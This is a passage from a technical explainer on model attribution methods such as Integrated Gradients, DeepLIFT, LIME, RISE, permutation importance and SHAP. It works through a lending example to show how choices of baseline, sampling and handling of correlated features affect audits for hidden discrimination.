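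The second claim, that only the straight line preserves symmetry, is also false. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a counterexample using paths that are straight where the symmetry condition applies and bend elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas call the counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds the requirement that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. Among single paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

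The case for the straight-line path is sound, but it depends on axioms that people can reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose. Engineers also use other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first to reduce noise, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other variants, including one that progressively blurs the image.

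None of these theorems selects a baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms from any starting point.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues tested on DNA sequences, achieves completeness without following a path from the baseline to the input. It runs the network once on each, then passes scores backwards. Its basic rule divides the change in a unit's output between the two runs by the change in its input, and uses this ratio in place of the slope used in backpropagation. If a ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, its output goes from 0 to 1, and the ratio is ½.

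For a single ReLU, this ratio equals the average slope between the two points, so DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree. The two methods may disagree when units feed into one another. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that both compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative, for inputs of zero or more. The first network subtracts the 1 just before its final ReLU. The second subtracts it from *x*₁ at the start and applies a separate ReLU to the result. Both networks' outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

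In the first network, the final ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the input goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and DeepLIFT gives 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT takes much less computation because it needs one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds, but a lender could change DeepLIFT's attributions by rewriting a model in a way that keeps every score the same.

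### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for image networks because it contains no objects. They warn that a near-zero output is not enough to make an image a good baseline. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

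*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines alternative baselines. Any single-colour baseline has the same blind spot as gradient times input, since pixels of that colour match the baseline and score zero. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this but favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred. An image of random noise will match some pixels by chance, so it works better to average the attributions over many such images. Other photographs from the training data can also serve as baselines.

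To compare these baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the top-ranked ones and measured how fast the correct class's score fell. The random noise and training photograph baselines did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it resembles the test's removal method. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, and all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than chance. They did not name a best baseline.

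Newer measurements also show that the choice of baseline has a large effect on scores and can change which attribution method scores higher. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for 500 ImageNet photographs on a test where higher scores are better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zeros image as the baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The guided variant scored higher with the first two baselines (0.254 and 0.332) but lower with the blurred copy (0.288).

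Readers also need to know how the developer encoded the data to interpret a baseline of "all zeros". Many image systems subtract the average colour from each picture before the network receives it, so zero means average rather than black. Suppose the lender stores each income as the amount above 20 and adjusts its model to compensate. Every score stays the same, but a baseline of zero now means an income of 20, and the refused applicant's income contributes +30 instead of +50. The attribution stays the same only if the lender converts the baseline along with the data. Zero can also be a meaningful value rather than a sign of missing data. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, where a value of zero would be fatal.

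### Average baselines and expected gradients

The average of a dataset may describe nobody, even though it seems a neutral baseline. With women coded as 0 and men as 1, the average applicant has a sex of about 0.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns about averages that never occur in the data. It also applies Integrated Gradients with an average baseline to a simple chaotic system and finds that every variable looks unimportant near the centre of the system's range, where the input is close to the baseline. Similarly, a loan applicant who is exactly average scores 20 and is refused, yet her income and debts both get an attribution of 0.

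Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, uses a whole dataset as the baseline. The software draws a person *x*′ from the data and a random α between 0 and 1, computes one term, and averages over many draws:

EGᵢ = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ

Lundstrom and colleagues state the matching form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. The average output can differ from the output for the average applicant. Suppose three-quarters of applicants earn 10 and one quarter earn 90. Their average income is 30, and the refused applicant's income contributes +20 relative to the average applicant. But the income part of the score is 10 for the first group and 50 for the second, which averages 20. Expected gradients therefore attributes 50 − 20 = +30 to her income.

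Expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to reach the correct total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often gives too much weight to irrelevant background in images. The method doesn't require a single baseline, but someone still has to choose the dataset that baselines are drawn from, as with Shapley values. That dataset could contain all applicants, recent applicants or approved ones, and an auditor may not have access to any of these.

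### Reference applicants for a refused loan

The average applicant is a poor reference for explaining a refusal, since the lender would refuse her too. The refused applicant scored 14 points more than the average, so the attribution explains why she did comparatively well. To explain the refusal, the reference should be someone the lender approved, such as an applicant with exactly 40 points. Many different applicants fit that description:

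| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: income 30, debts 5 | 20 | +20 | −6 |
| Barely approved: income 60, debts 5 | 40 | 0 | −6 |
| Barely approved: income 45, debts 2.5 | 40 | +5 | −11 |
| Barely approved: income 40, debts 0 | 40 | +10 | −16 |

The second row has the clearest interpretation because that reference differs from her only in debt. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical models, similarly defines a perfect counterfactual baseline as a neutral case that differs from the input only in a minimal set of features. It proves that those features then receive the entire attribution. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) similarly compares microscope slides of tissue with tumours to slides without them. It reports that this was more informative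 than using zeros or the dataset average as the baseline.

There can be more than one such baseline. Another applicant, with an income of 42 and debts of 3, scores 36. She would reach 40 with an income of 46 or with debts of 1. Income gets −4 and debt gets 0 if the first alternative is the baseline, and these values are swapped if the second is, so the lender could truthfully blame either her income or her debts.

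### Who chooses the baseline

The freedom to choose a baseline gives auditors a reason for suspicion. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the baseline as "not a benign implementation detail". Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero whenever it has the same value in the input and the baseline. A lender that compares each refused applicant with an approved applicant from the same postcode will therefore always report a contribution of zero for postcode, even if its model penalises applicants from half the city. The calculation is correct and the total passes the completeness check, but a chart that omits the baseline doesn't show why postcode scored zero.

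The reply is that different questions should have different answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls an explicit baseline a possible advantage because "it states the question being asked". Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, the documentation for a commercial explanation tool, likewise tells customers to choose a baseline relevant to their question and cautions that a different baseline may change the attributions significantly. On this view, the lender in the example calculated correctly, but the question it answered, "how does she differ from approved people in her own neighbourhood?", is useless for finding a postcode penalty.

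This reply is convincing when the person asking the question also chooses the baseline, as when an engineer debugs her own model. In an audit, the audited party may choose the baseline, possibly after seeing the results. The auditor should therefore set the rule for choosing baselines before seeing any attributions, apply it to every applicant, and record the baseline's values, the model's score for it, and the number of integration steps. An auditor looking for a penalty on a particular feature should use a baseline that sets that feature to its most favourable value, such as a risk index of 0.

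An auditor who has to estimate the gradients from numerical scores needs a new estimate at every step. For a model with 30 numerical features, each estimate takes 31 queries, so 100 steps take about 3,100 queries per applicant.

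## Perturbing and removing features

An auditor who cannot compute a model's gradients can change part of the input, rerun the model and compare the outputs, which is simpler than estimating the gradients. This works on any model, including decision trees. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features.

### Occlusion

Occlusion's score for feature *i* is:

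φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* replaced)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across each picture and made a heat map of the probability of the correct class at every position. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In another picture, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

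Removing features one at a time understates their importance when one can substitute for another. For *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1), with removed features set to 0, removing either feature leaves the output at 1. Both therefore score 0, although removing both would lower the output to 0. For *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the same point, the scores are too high, because each feature scores 1 and the total is twice the change from removing both.

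Missing a feature that affects the decision is the more dangerous error in an audit. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points if either the postcode or the first name suggests a certain ethnic group. If an applicant's postcode and name both suggest it, changing one leaves the deduction in place, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. Removing features in pairs would reveal the deduction, and 30 features form only 435 pairs. But if a third feature, such as place of birth, also triggered the deduction, removing pairs would miss it too, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. Shapley methods average a feature's effect over all these combinations, usually estimating the average from a sample.

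### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove many parts of an image at once, at random:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep or remove each cell with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, with soft edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset to make a mask.
3. Multiply the picture by the mask, which darkens the removed areas to zero, and record the class score.
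4. Repeat this thousands of times, and give each pixel the average class score over the masks that kept it.

In symbols, with *N* masks *M*ₖ and an average mask value of E[*M*]:

*S*(pixel) ≈ (1 / (*N* × E[*M*])) Σₖ *f*(picture × *M*ₖ) × *M*ₖ(pixel)

The cells are coarse because slight changes to scattered single pixels can change a classifier's score sharply, and because there are far too many pixel-by-pixel masks to sample well. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing is equivalent to using an all-zeros baseline.

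A RISE score is the model's average output when a feature is kept, rather than a difference between outputs with and without it, so a feature the model ignores does not score zero. Suppose the model computes max(*x*₁, *x*₂), both inputs are 1, and RISE keeps each feature half the time, setting removed features to 0. Then *x*₁ and *x*₂ both score 1. An unused third feature scores ¾, because the output is 1 in three of the four combinations of keeping or removing *x*₁ and *x*₂. An auditor can therefore compare pixels within a map, but a positive score isn't evidence that the model uses that pixel.

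Petsiuk and colleagues checked how often the highest point of a map fell inside the box that people had drawn around an object. On a standard photograph collection, RISE succeeded in 87.3% of cases for the network VGG16, against 80.0% for the best method that used the network's internals. For the network ResNet50, it succeeded in 88.9% of cases, against 90.6% for CAM. These success rates, averaged over many photographs, had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point over three runs. Petsiuk and colleagues also show single maps with background noise caused by the limited number of masks.

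Researchers still use RISE. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control, with 4,000 masks per image. If a method that reads a network's internals is no more faithful than RISE, the extra access has not helped.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complex model's answers. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), has four steps:

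1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Create variants of the input with random parts removed, and query the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with at most *K* parts to the outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution.

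The objective is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *g* is a candidate from the class *G* of simple models, *z* is a variant, and *z*′ is a list with a one for each part present in *z* and a zero for each part absent. *D* is a distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. *L* measures how badly *g* matches the model near *x*, and Ω penalises complexity, in this case by ruling out any *g* with more than *K* parts.

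In one demonstration, LIME explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words LIME ranked highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The problem could be confirmed in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

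The two small functions show how LIME relates to the other methods. The LIME rows below use all four combinations of present and absent features.

| Method | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1) | *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| LIME, very large σ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RISE, features kept half the time | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

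As σ shrinks, LIME's scores approach those of occlusion, because the variant with both features missing loses its influence. With a very large σ, all four variants count equally, and LIME gives the same scores to a model in which either feature is enough and to one that needs both.

### Width, seed and grouping

The refused applicant's income of 60 is 10 above the lender's cap. Suppose LIME samples incomes evenly around 60 and fits a line to the scores. For the same model, income gets a coefficient of 0.002 with a kernel width of σ = 5, 0.08 with σ = 10 and 0.24 with σ = 20. The coefficient grows because a wider kernel puts more of the weight on people below the cap.

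*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds that the width of the neighbourhood substantially affects LIME's explanations and that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing it. In its simulation, where the true structure was known, narrow neighbourhoods recovered that structure more clearly. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width for a highly non-linear model, but a black-box auditor may not know how non-linear the model is. A narrow neighbourhood also wastes queries, since samples far outside it carry almost no weight.

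The random seed determines which variants the software creates. With σ = 10, about 8% of the weight in the income example falls below the cap. If the software drew only 20 samples from that neighbourhood, about one run in five would include no variants below the cap and give income an attribution of exactly 0. More samples reduce this variation but require more queries.

Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists differences between runs among LIME's limitations. Galinkin cites a 2018 comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which perturbation methods gave less consistent explanations than gradient methods after small changes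 to the input.

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate, and an audited party could try several seeds and report the most convenient result. An auditor can instead run LIME several times with different seeds and measure how consistent the results are. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this by averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, where 1 means that all runs rank the parts identically. A few runs may be enough, since the stability measure in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) changed little with the number of runs for LIME and SHAP, although five runs gave a mildly different result on one dataset.

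The grouping of features can matter more than either. If LIME treats *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the max example as a single part, that part gets the whole output of 1, but as separate parts they get at most 0.5 each. The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain some patterns, however the image is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". For tables of numbers, LIME software can sort values such as incomes into bins, and the number of bins also changes the result.

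Researchers have proposed many repairs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys variants of LIME and sorts the problems they address into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency. *Green LIME* selects sample points using the statistical theory of experimental design instead of drawing them all at random. It also describes a method by Visani, Bagli and Chesani that chooses the width by balancing two criteria, which takes a lot of computation because LIME must be run several times. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the samples. This number is useful for an auditor to request, because a poor fit means the coefficients do not describe the model even near the applicant.

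### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance, the global measure that shuffles one feature among all the applicants, in 2001. Its formula is:

importanceⱼ = Σᵢ [ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

Here *y*ᵢ is the true outcome for person *i*, and *L* is now the penalty for a wrong prediction. The calculation takes little compute, doesn't require choosing a width, and varies little between runs because it averages over many people. But an auditor needs the true outcomes, and a lender does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

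The averaging can hide a severe effect on a small group. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, a feature's expected importance per person is 2 × weight² × variance. If debts have a weight of −2 and a standard deviation of 3, their importance is 72. A flag that lowers an applicant's score by 20 points but applies to one person in a hundred has an importance of only about 8.

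### Inputs the model never met

Replacing a feature's value can create an input that could not occur. Suppose a lender never considers loans whose yearly repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. An applicant earns 60 and asks for a loan with yearly repayments of 15. Shuffling gives her another applicant's income of 10 but leaves her repayments at 15, so she owes more each year than she earns. The training data included no such applicant, so training did not determine what the model should output for her.

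Two models can agree on every real applicant and still give different attributions. Model A computes income minus repayments. Model B also subtracts another 100 if repayments exceed income. Both give a score of 45 to an applicant with an income of 60 and repayments of 15. Changing the income to 10 lowers the score to −5 in Model A and −105 in Model B. The contribution of income, measured by the drop in score, is therefore 50 in Model A and 150 in Model B.

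Hooker and Mentch describe a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They also measured the effect of shuffling correlated features in artificial data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight, in both random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. This happened because hardly any training examples combined a high value of one correlated feature with a low value of the other. A forest's predictions for such combinations come from distant data points, so the predictions can change with a feature that has no influence on the outcome.

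Plain linear models ranked the features correctly, but shuffling can still mislead when the model is a linear regression. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a classic dataset of Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the feature's importance fell to 0.72 with one technique, which moved it from first place to a minor role, and to 54 with another. The result therefore depends on how "plausible" is defined. Their random forest was much less affected.

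Images have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon. A grey square placed over part of an image can also count as evidence for some class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that covers the area with random pixels instead.

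Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from this criticism because it examines the model's behaviour close to real data. This reason holds only if the neighbourhood is narrow, but LIME also samples distant points. *Regional Explanations* argues that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on one another.

One remedy is to draw the replacement from people who resemble the applicant in every other respect, so that her substitute income could support repayments of 15. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Another remedy is to retrain the model without the feature and measure how much worse it predicts. But retraining produces a different model, so it measures how useful the feature is rather than how the audited model uses it.

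Both remedies give low scores to features that have close substitutes. In the ten-feature example, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the true importance of each correlated feature under realistic replacement from 0.167 to 0.033, although the feature's weight stays the same. If a lender's model uses both postcode and a near-duplicate, such as the branch where people apply, each may look unimportant. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing such features together and then retraining.

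An auditor looking for a hidden dependence may still want to use unrealistic inputs. If changing the postcode changes the output for an impossible applicant, the model uses postcode. The auditor then has to find a realistic pair of applicants that shows the same effect before concluding that the dependence affects anyone.

### Queries and access

| Method and setting | Queries |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 30 features, one applicant | 31 |
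| Occlusion, 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, 224-pixel picture | 442 |
| LIME, one prediction | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| RISE, one picture | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Permutation importance, 30 features, 1,000 applicants | 31,000 |

Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison is the source for the image settings and the lower LIME figure. The upper LIME figure comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 timing test. With 5,000 samples, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. An outsider may instead be limited by the price of each query or the number of queries the interface allows.

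These methods can work with black-box access even when the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", because they change the input more than a gradient estimate does. Replacing the refused applicant's debts with the average changes the answer to "approve", but replacing her income does not. LIME also accepts either a probability or a yes-or-no answer. However, choosing realistic replacement values requires applicant data, which the lender usually holds.

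## Shapley values and correlated features

Occlusion missed the lender's 10-point deduction when either the applicant's postcode or her first name was enough to trigger it. Shapley values avoid this error by also measuring what a feature adds when other features are missing.

### Shapley's rule

The rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share what they earn together. The survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let *v*(*S*) be the profit when only the employees in the set *S* work. If employee *i* joins them, she adds *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). With *n* employees, her Shapley value is a weighted average of these additions over every set *S* that does not include her:

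φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here |*S*| is the number of employees in *S*, and *n*! is the number of orders in which all *n* can arrive. The weight is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before her. The value is therefore the average of what she adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

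For a model, the features take the place of the employees. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have baseline values. For *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), there are two orders:

| Order | *x*₁ adds | *x*₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₂ first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

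In the lender's case, occlusion gave both postcode and first name 0. Their Shapley values, relative to an applicant with no deduction, are −5 each. If place of birth also triggers the deduction, all three get −3.3. The deduction shows up in the Shapley values however many features can trigger it, but each feature's value shrinks as the number of those features grows.

For the product *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the same point, each feature also gets a Shapley value of 0.5, the same score LIME gave it with a very large σ. An auditor therefore cannot tell from Shapley values what a single change would do.

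### The axioms

Shapley derived his rule from three axioms, and it is the only rule that satisfies all three. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets them out. First, the players' values must add up to what the whole group earns, and a player who never adds anything must get zero. Second, relabelling the players must not change their values, so interchangeable players get equal amounts. Third, if the group plays two games, each player's value in the combined game must be the sum of her values in the two.

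These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but it is less clear that they suit models. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object mainly to the axiom about combined games, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "mathematically convenient". The axiom works well for models that add up the effects of separate features. In a linear model with independent features, each feature gets its weight times its distance from the average, as most people would expect. But when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share regardless of its size. With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10, the output is 10 and each gets 5. Kumar and colleagues accept that dropping the axiom would be worse for linear models, because the remaining axioms would allow every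 feature that has any effect to get the same number.

Raising a feature with a positive Shapley value can lower the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and a person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. Her *x* therefore has a Shapley value of +2, but any increase in it would lower her score.

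### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier Shapley-based methods all produce the same kind of explanation: a constant plus one number for each feature present. They proved that, for a fixed definition of a missing feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once:

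- Local accuracy: this is completeness, with the constant as the reference output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its attribution does not fall.

They called the resulting attributions SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations.

The theorem does not specify how to treat missing features. Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given the applicant's values for the features in *S*. This expectation is difficult to compute, so their general-purpose algorithms assume that features are independent and fill in missing values without regard to the known ones. When features are correlated, the definition and the algorithms give different attributions, though both sets are Shapley values.

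Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP matches people's intuitions. In one story, three men earned money based on the highest score any of them achieved. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and earned $5 in total, which Shapley's rule divides into $3, $2 and $0 respectively. Participants' answers in this and a similar test agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. But the participants already knew how the output was produced, whereas auditors use attributions because they don't know how a model produced its output.

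### Avoiding 2ⁿ evaluations

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of present and missing features. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast exact method that works for every model. Software either estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features and add the features one at a time in each order. With 30 features and one baseline, each order takes 31 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 3,000. Filling in the missing features from each of 100 reference applicants would take 100 times as many. The estimates vary with the orders drawn, but they add up to the correct total if all features share the same orders, since every order starts at the baseline and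 ends at the applicant.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a regression like LIME's but gives each combination of features a different weight:

weight = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|) ]

where C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, a combination with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and one with two present has a weight of 0.125. The empty and full combinations have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all combinations with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. For the max function, it gives 0.5 and 0.5, whereas LIME with σ = 1 gave 0.27 and 0.27.

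Chen and colleagues compared estimated Shapley values with exact values on three datasets. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, the most accurate method was a form of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled combination of features with its opposite. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that draw more samples for features with variable contributions did better.

TreeSHAP works on decision trees and sums of trees. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can calculate the contributions leaf by leaf instead of running the model on every combination of features. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact values relative to a chosen set of reference people. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no reference set. When the tree tests a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Both variants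 require the tree itself, so an auditor with only black-box access has to use KernelSHAP or sample random feature orders.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The two definitions of *v*(*S*) differ in where the missing values come from:

Interventional: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest), with *X*_rest drawn from all applicants

Conditional: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*X*) over applicants with *X*_S = *x*_S

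*x*_S stands for the applicant's values of the features in *S*, and *X*_rest for the other features. For the applicant with yearly repayments of 15, the interventional version may substitute an income of 10, while the conditional version draws only from the incomes of people with the same repayments. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions give the same result only when the features are independent.

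Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional one "observational". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "SHAP values" to mean the interventional version, although Lundberg and Lee's definition was conditional.

The conditional version is much harder to compute because few people in the data match the applicant exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else shares. Software can accept near matches, assume that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, or train a second model to predict the first model's output when some features are hidden. If it trains a second model, the auditor has to trust that model too, and she can rarely check it because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

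### When postcode matches ethnicity

Suppose a lender's model gives 10 points to applicants with northern postcodes, subtracts 10 from those with southern postcodes and uses nothing else. Half the applicants live in each area, so the average score is 0. Everyone in the south belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the north to another. An auditor adds ethnicity to the list of features and explains a southern applicant's score of −10:

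| Features known | Interventional *v*(*S*) | Conditional *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode only | −10 | −10 |
| Ethnicity only | 0 | −10 |
| Both | −10 | −10 |

In the interventional version, ethnicity adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and postcode gets −10. In the conditional version, ethnicity adds −10 if it comes first, because everyone in her ethnic group scores −10, and 0 if it comes second. Ethnicity therefore gets the average, −5, and so does postcode.

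In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the match between ethnicity and postcode is imperfect. If 90% of each ethnic group lived in its usual area, the average score for the applicant's group would be −8. The conditional version would then give ethnicity −4 and postcode −6, while the interventional version would still give 0 and −10.

An investigator can conclude from an interventional score of 0 that editing the ethnicity field would not change the decision, but not that the lender treats the groups alike, since every member of one group scores 20 points lower than every member of the other. The 2019 Apple Card case raised a similar concern. According to Cickovic and Serafino's *Explainability in machine learning*, women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input.

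The conditional score of −5 reflects the connection with ethnicity, but it doesn't show that the lender uses ethnicity. A second lender whose model used ethnicity and ignored postcode would give every real applicant the same score as the first. The conditional version would therefore give −5 and −5 for both lenders, whereas the interventional version would distinguish them. Chen and colleagues mention a real example, a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. The conditional version still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

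The −5 is also a poor measure of the disparity, because it depends on which other features are on the list. If the branch where people apply also matches ethnicity exactly, adding it reduces ethnicity's share to −3.3. With ten matching features, the share is −1. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore reach different numbers. An investigator would do better to test for direct use of ethnicity by changing that field or computing interventional values. Comparing the groups' average scores is a better way to measure the disparity and doesn't require Shapley values.

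Choosing a conditional method in the software may not reveal the proxy either. Kumar and colleagues note that TreeSHAP's conditional variant assigns an attribution of 0 to features the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about them. If the lender's model were a tree that tests only postcode, path-dependent TreeSHAP would assign 0 to ethnicity.

### True to the model or true to the data

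Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the output, and changing one leaves the others as they were. To find an entry's effect, the software should therefore draw the other entries from their ordinary distribution, however ethnicity and postcode are related in the outside world. On this view, the independence assumption in Lundberg and Lee's algorithms corrects a mistake in their definition, and better conditional estimates make SHAP worse.

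Their main evidence is a two-feature example, structured like the postcode case, in which an unused feature gets a nonzero value. This doesn't violate Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the game *v*, not to the model *f*. In the conditional game, learning someone's ethnicity changes the expected score.

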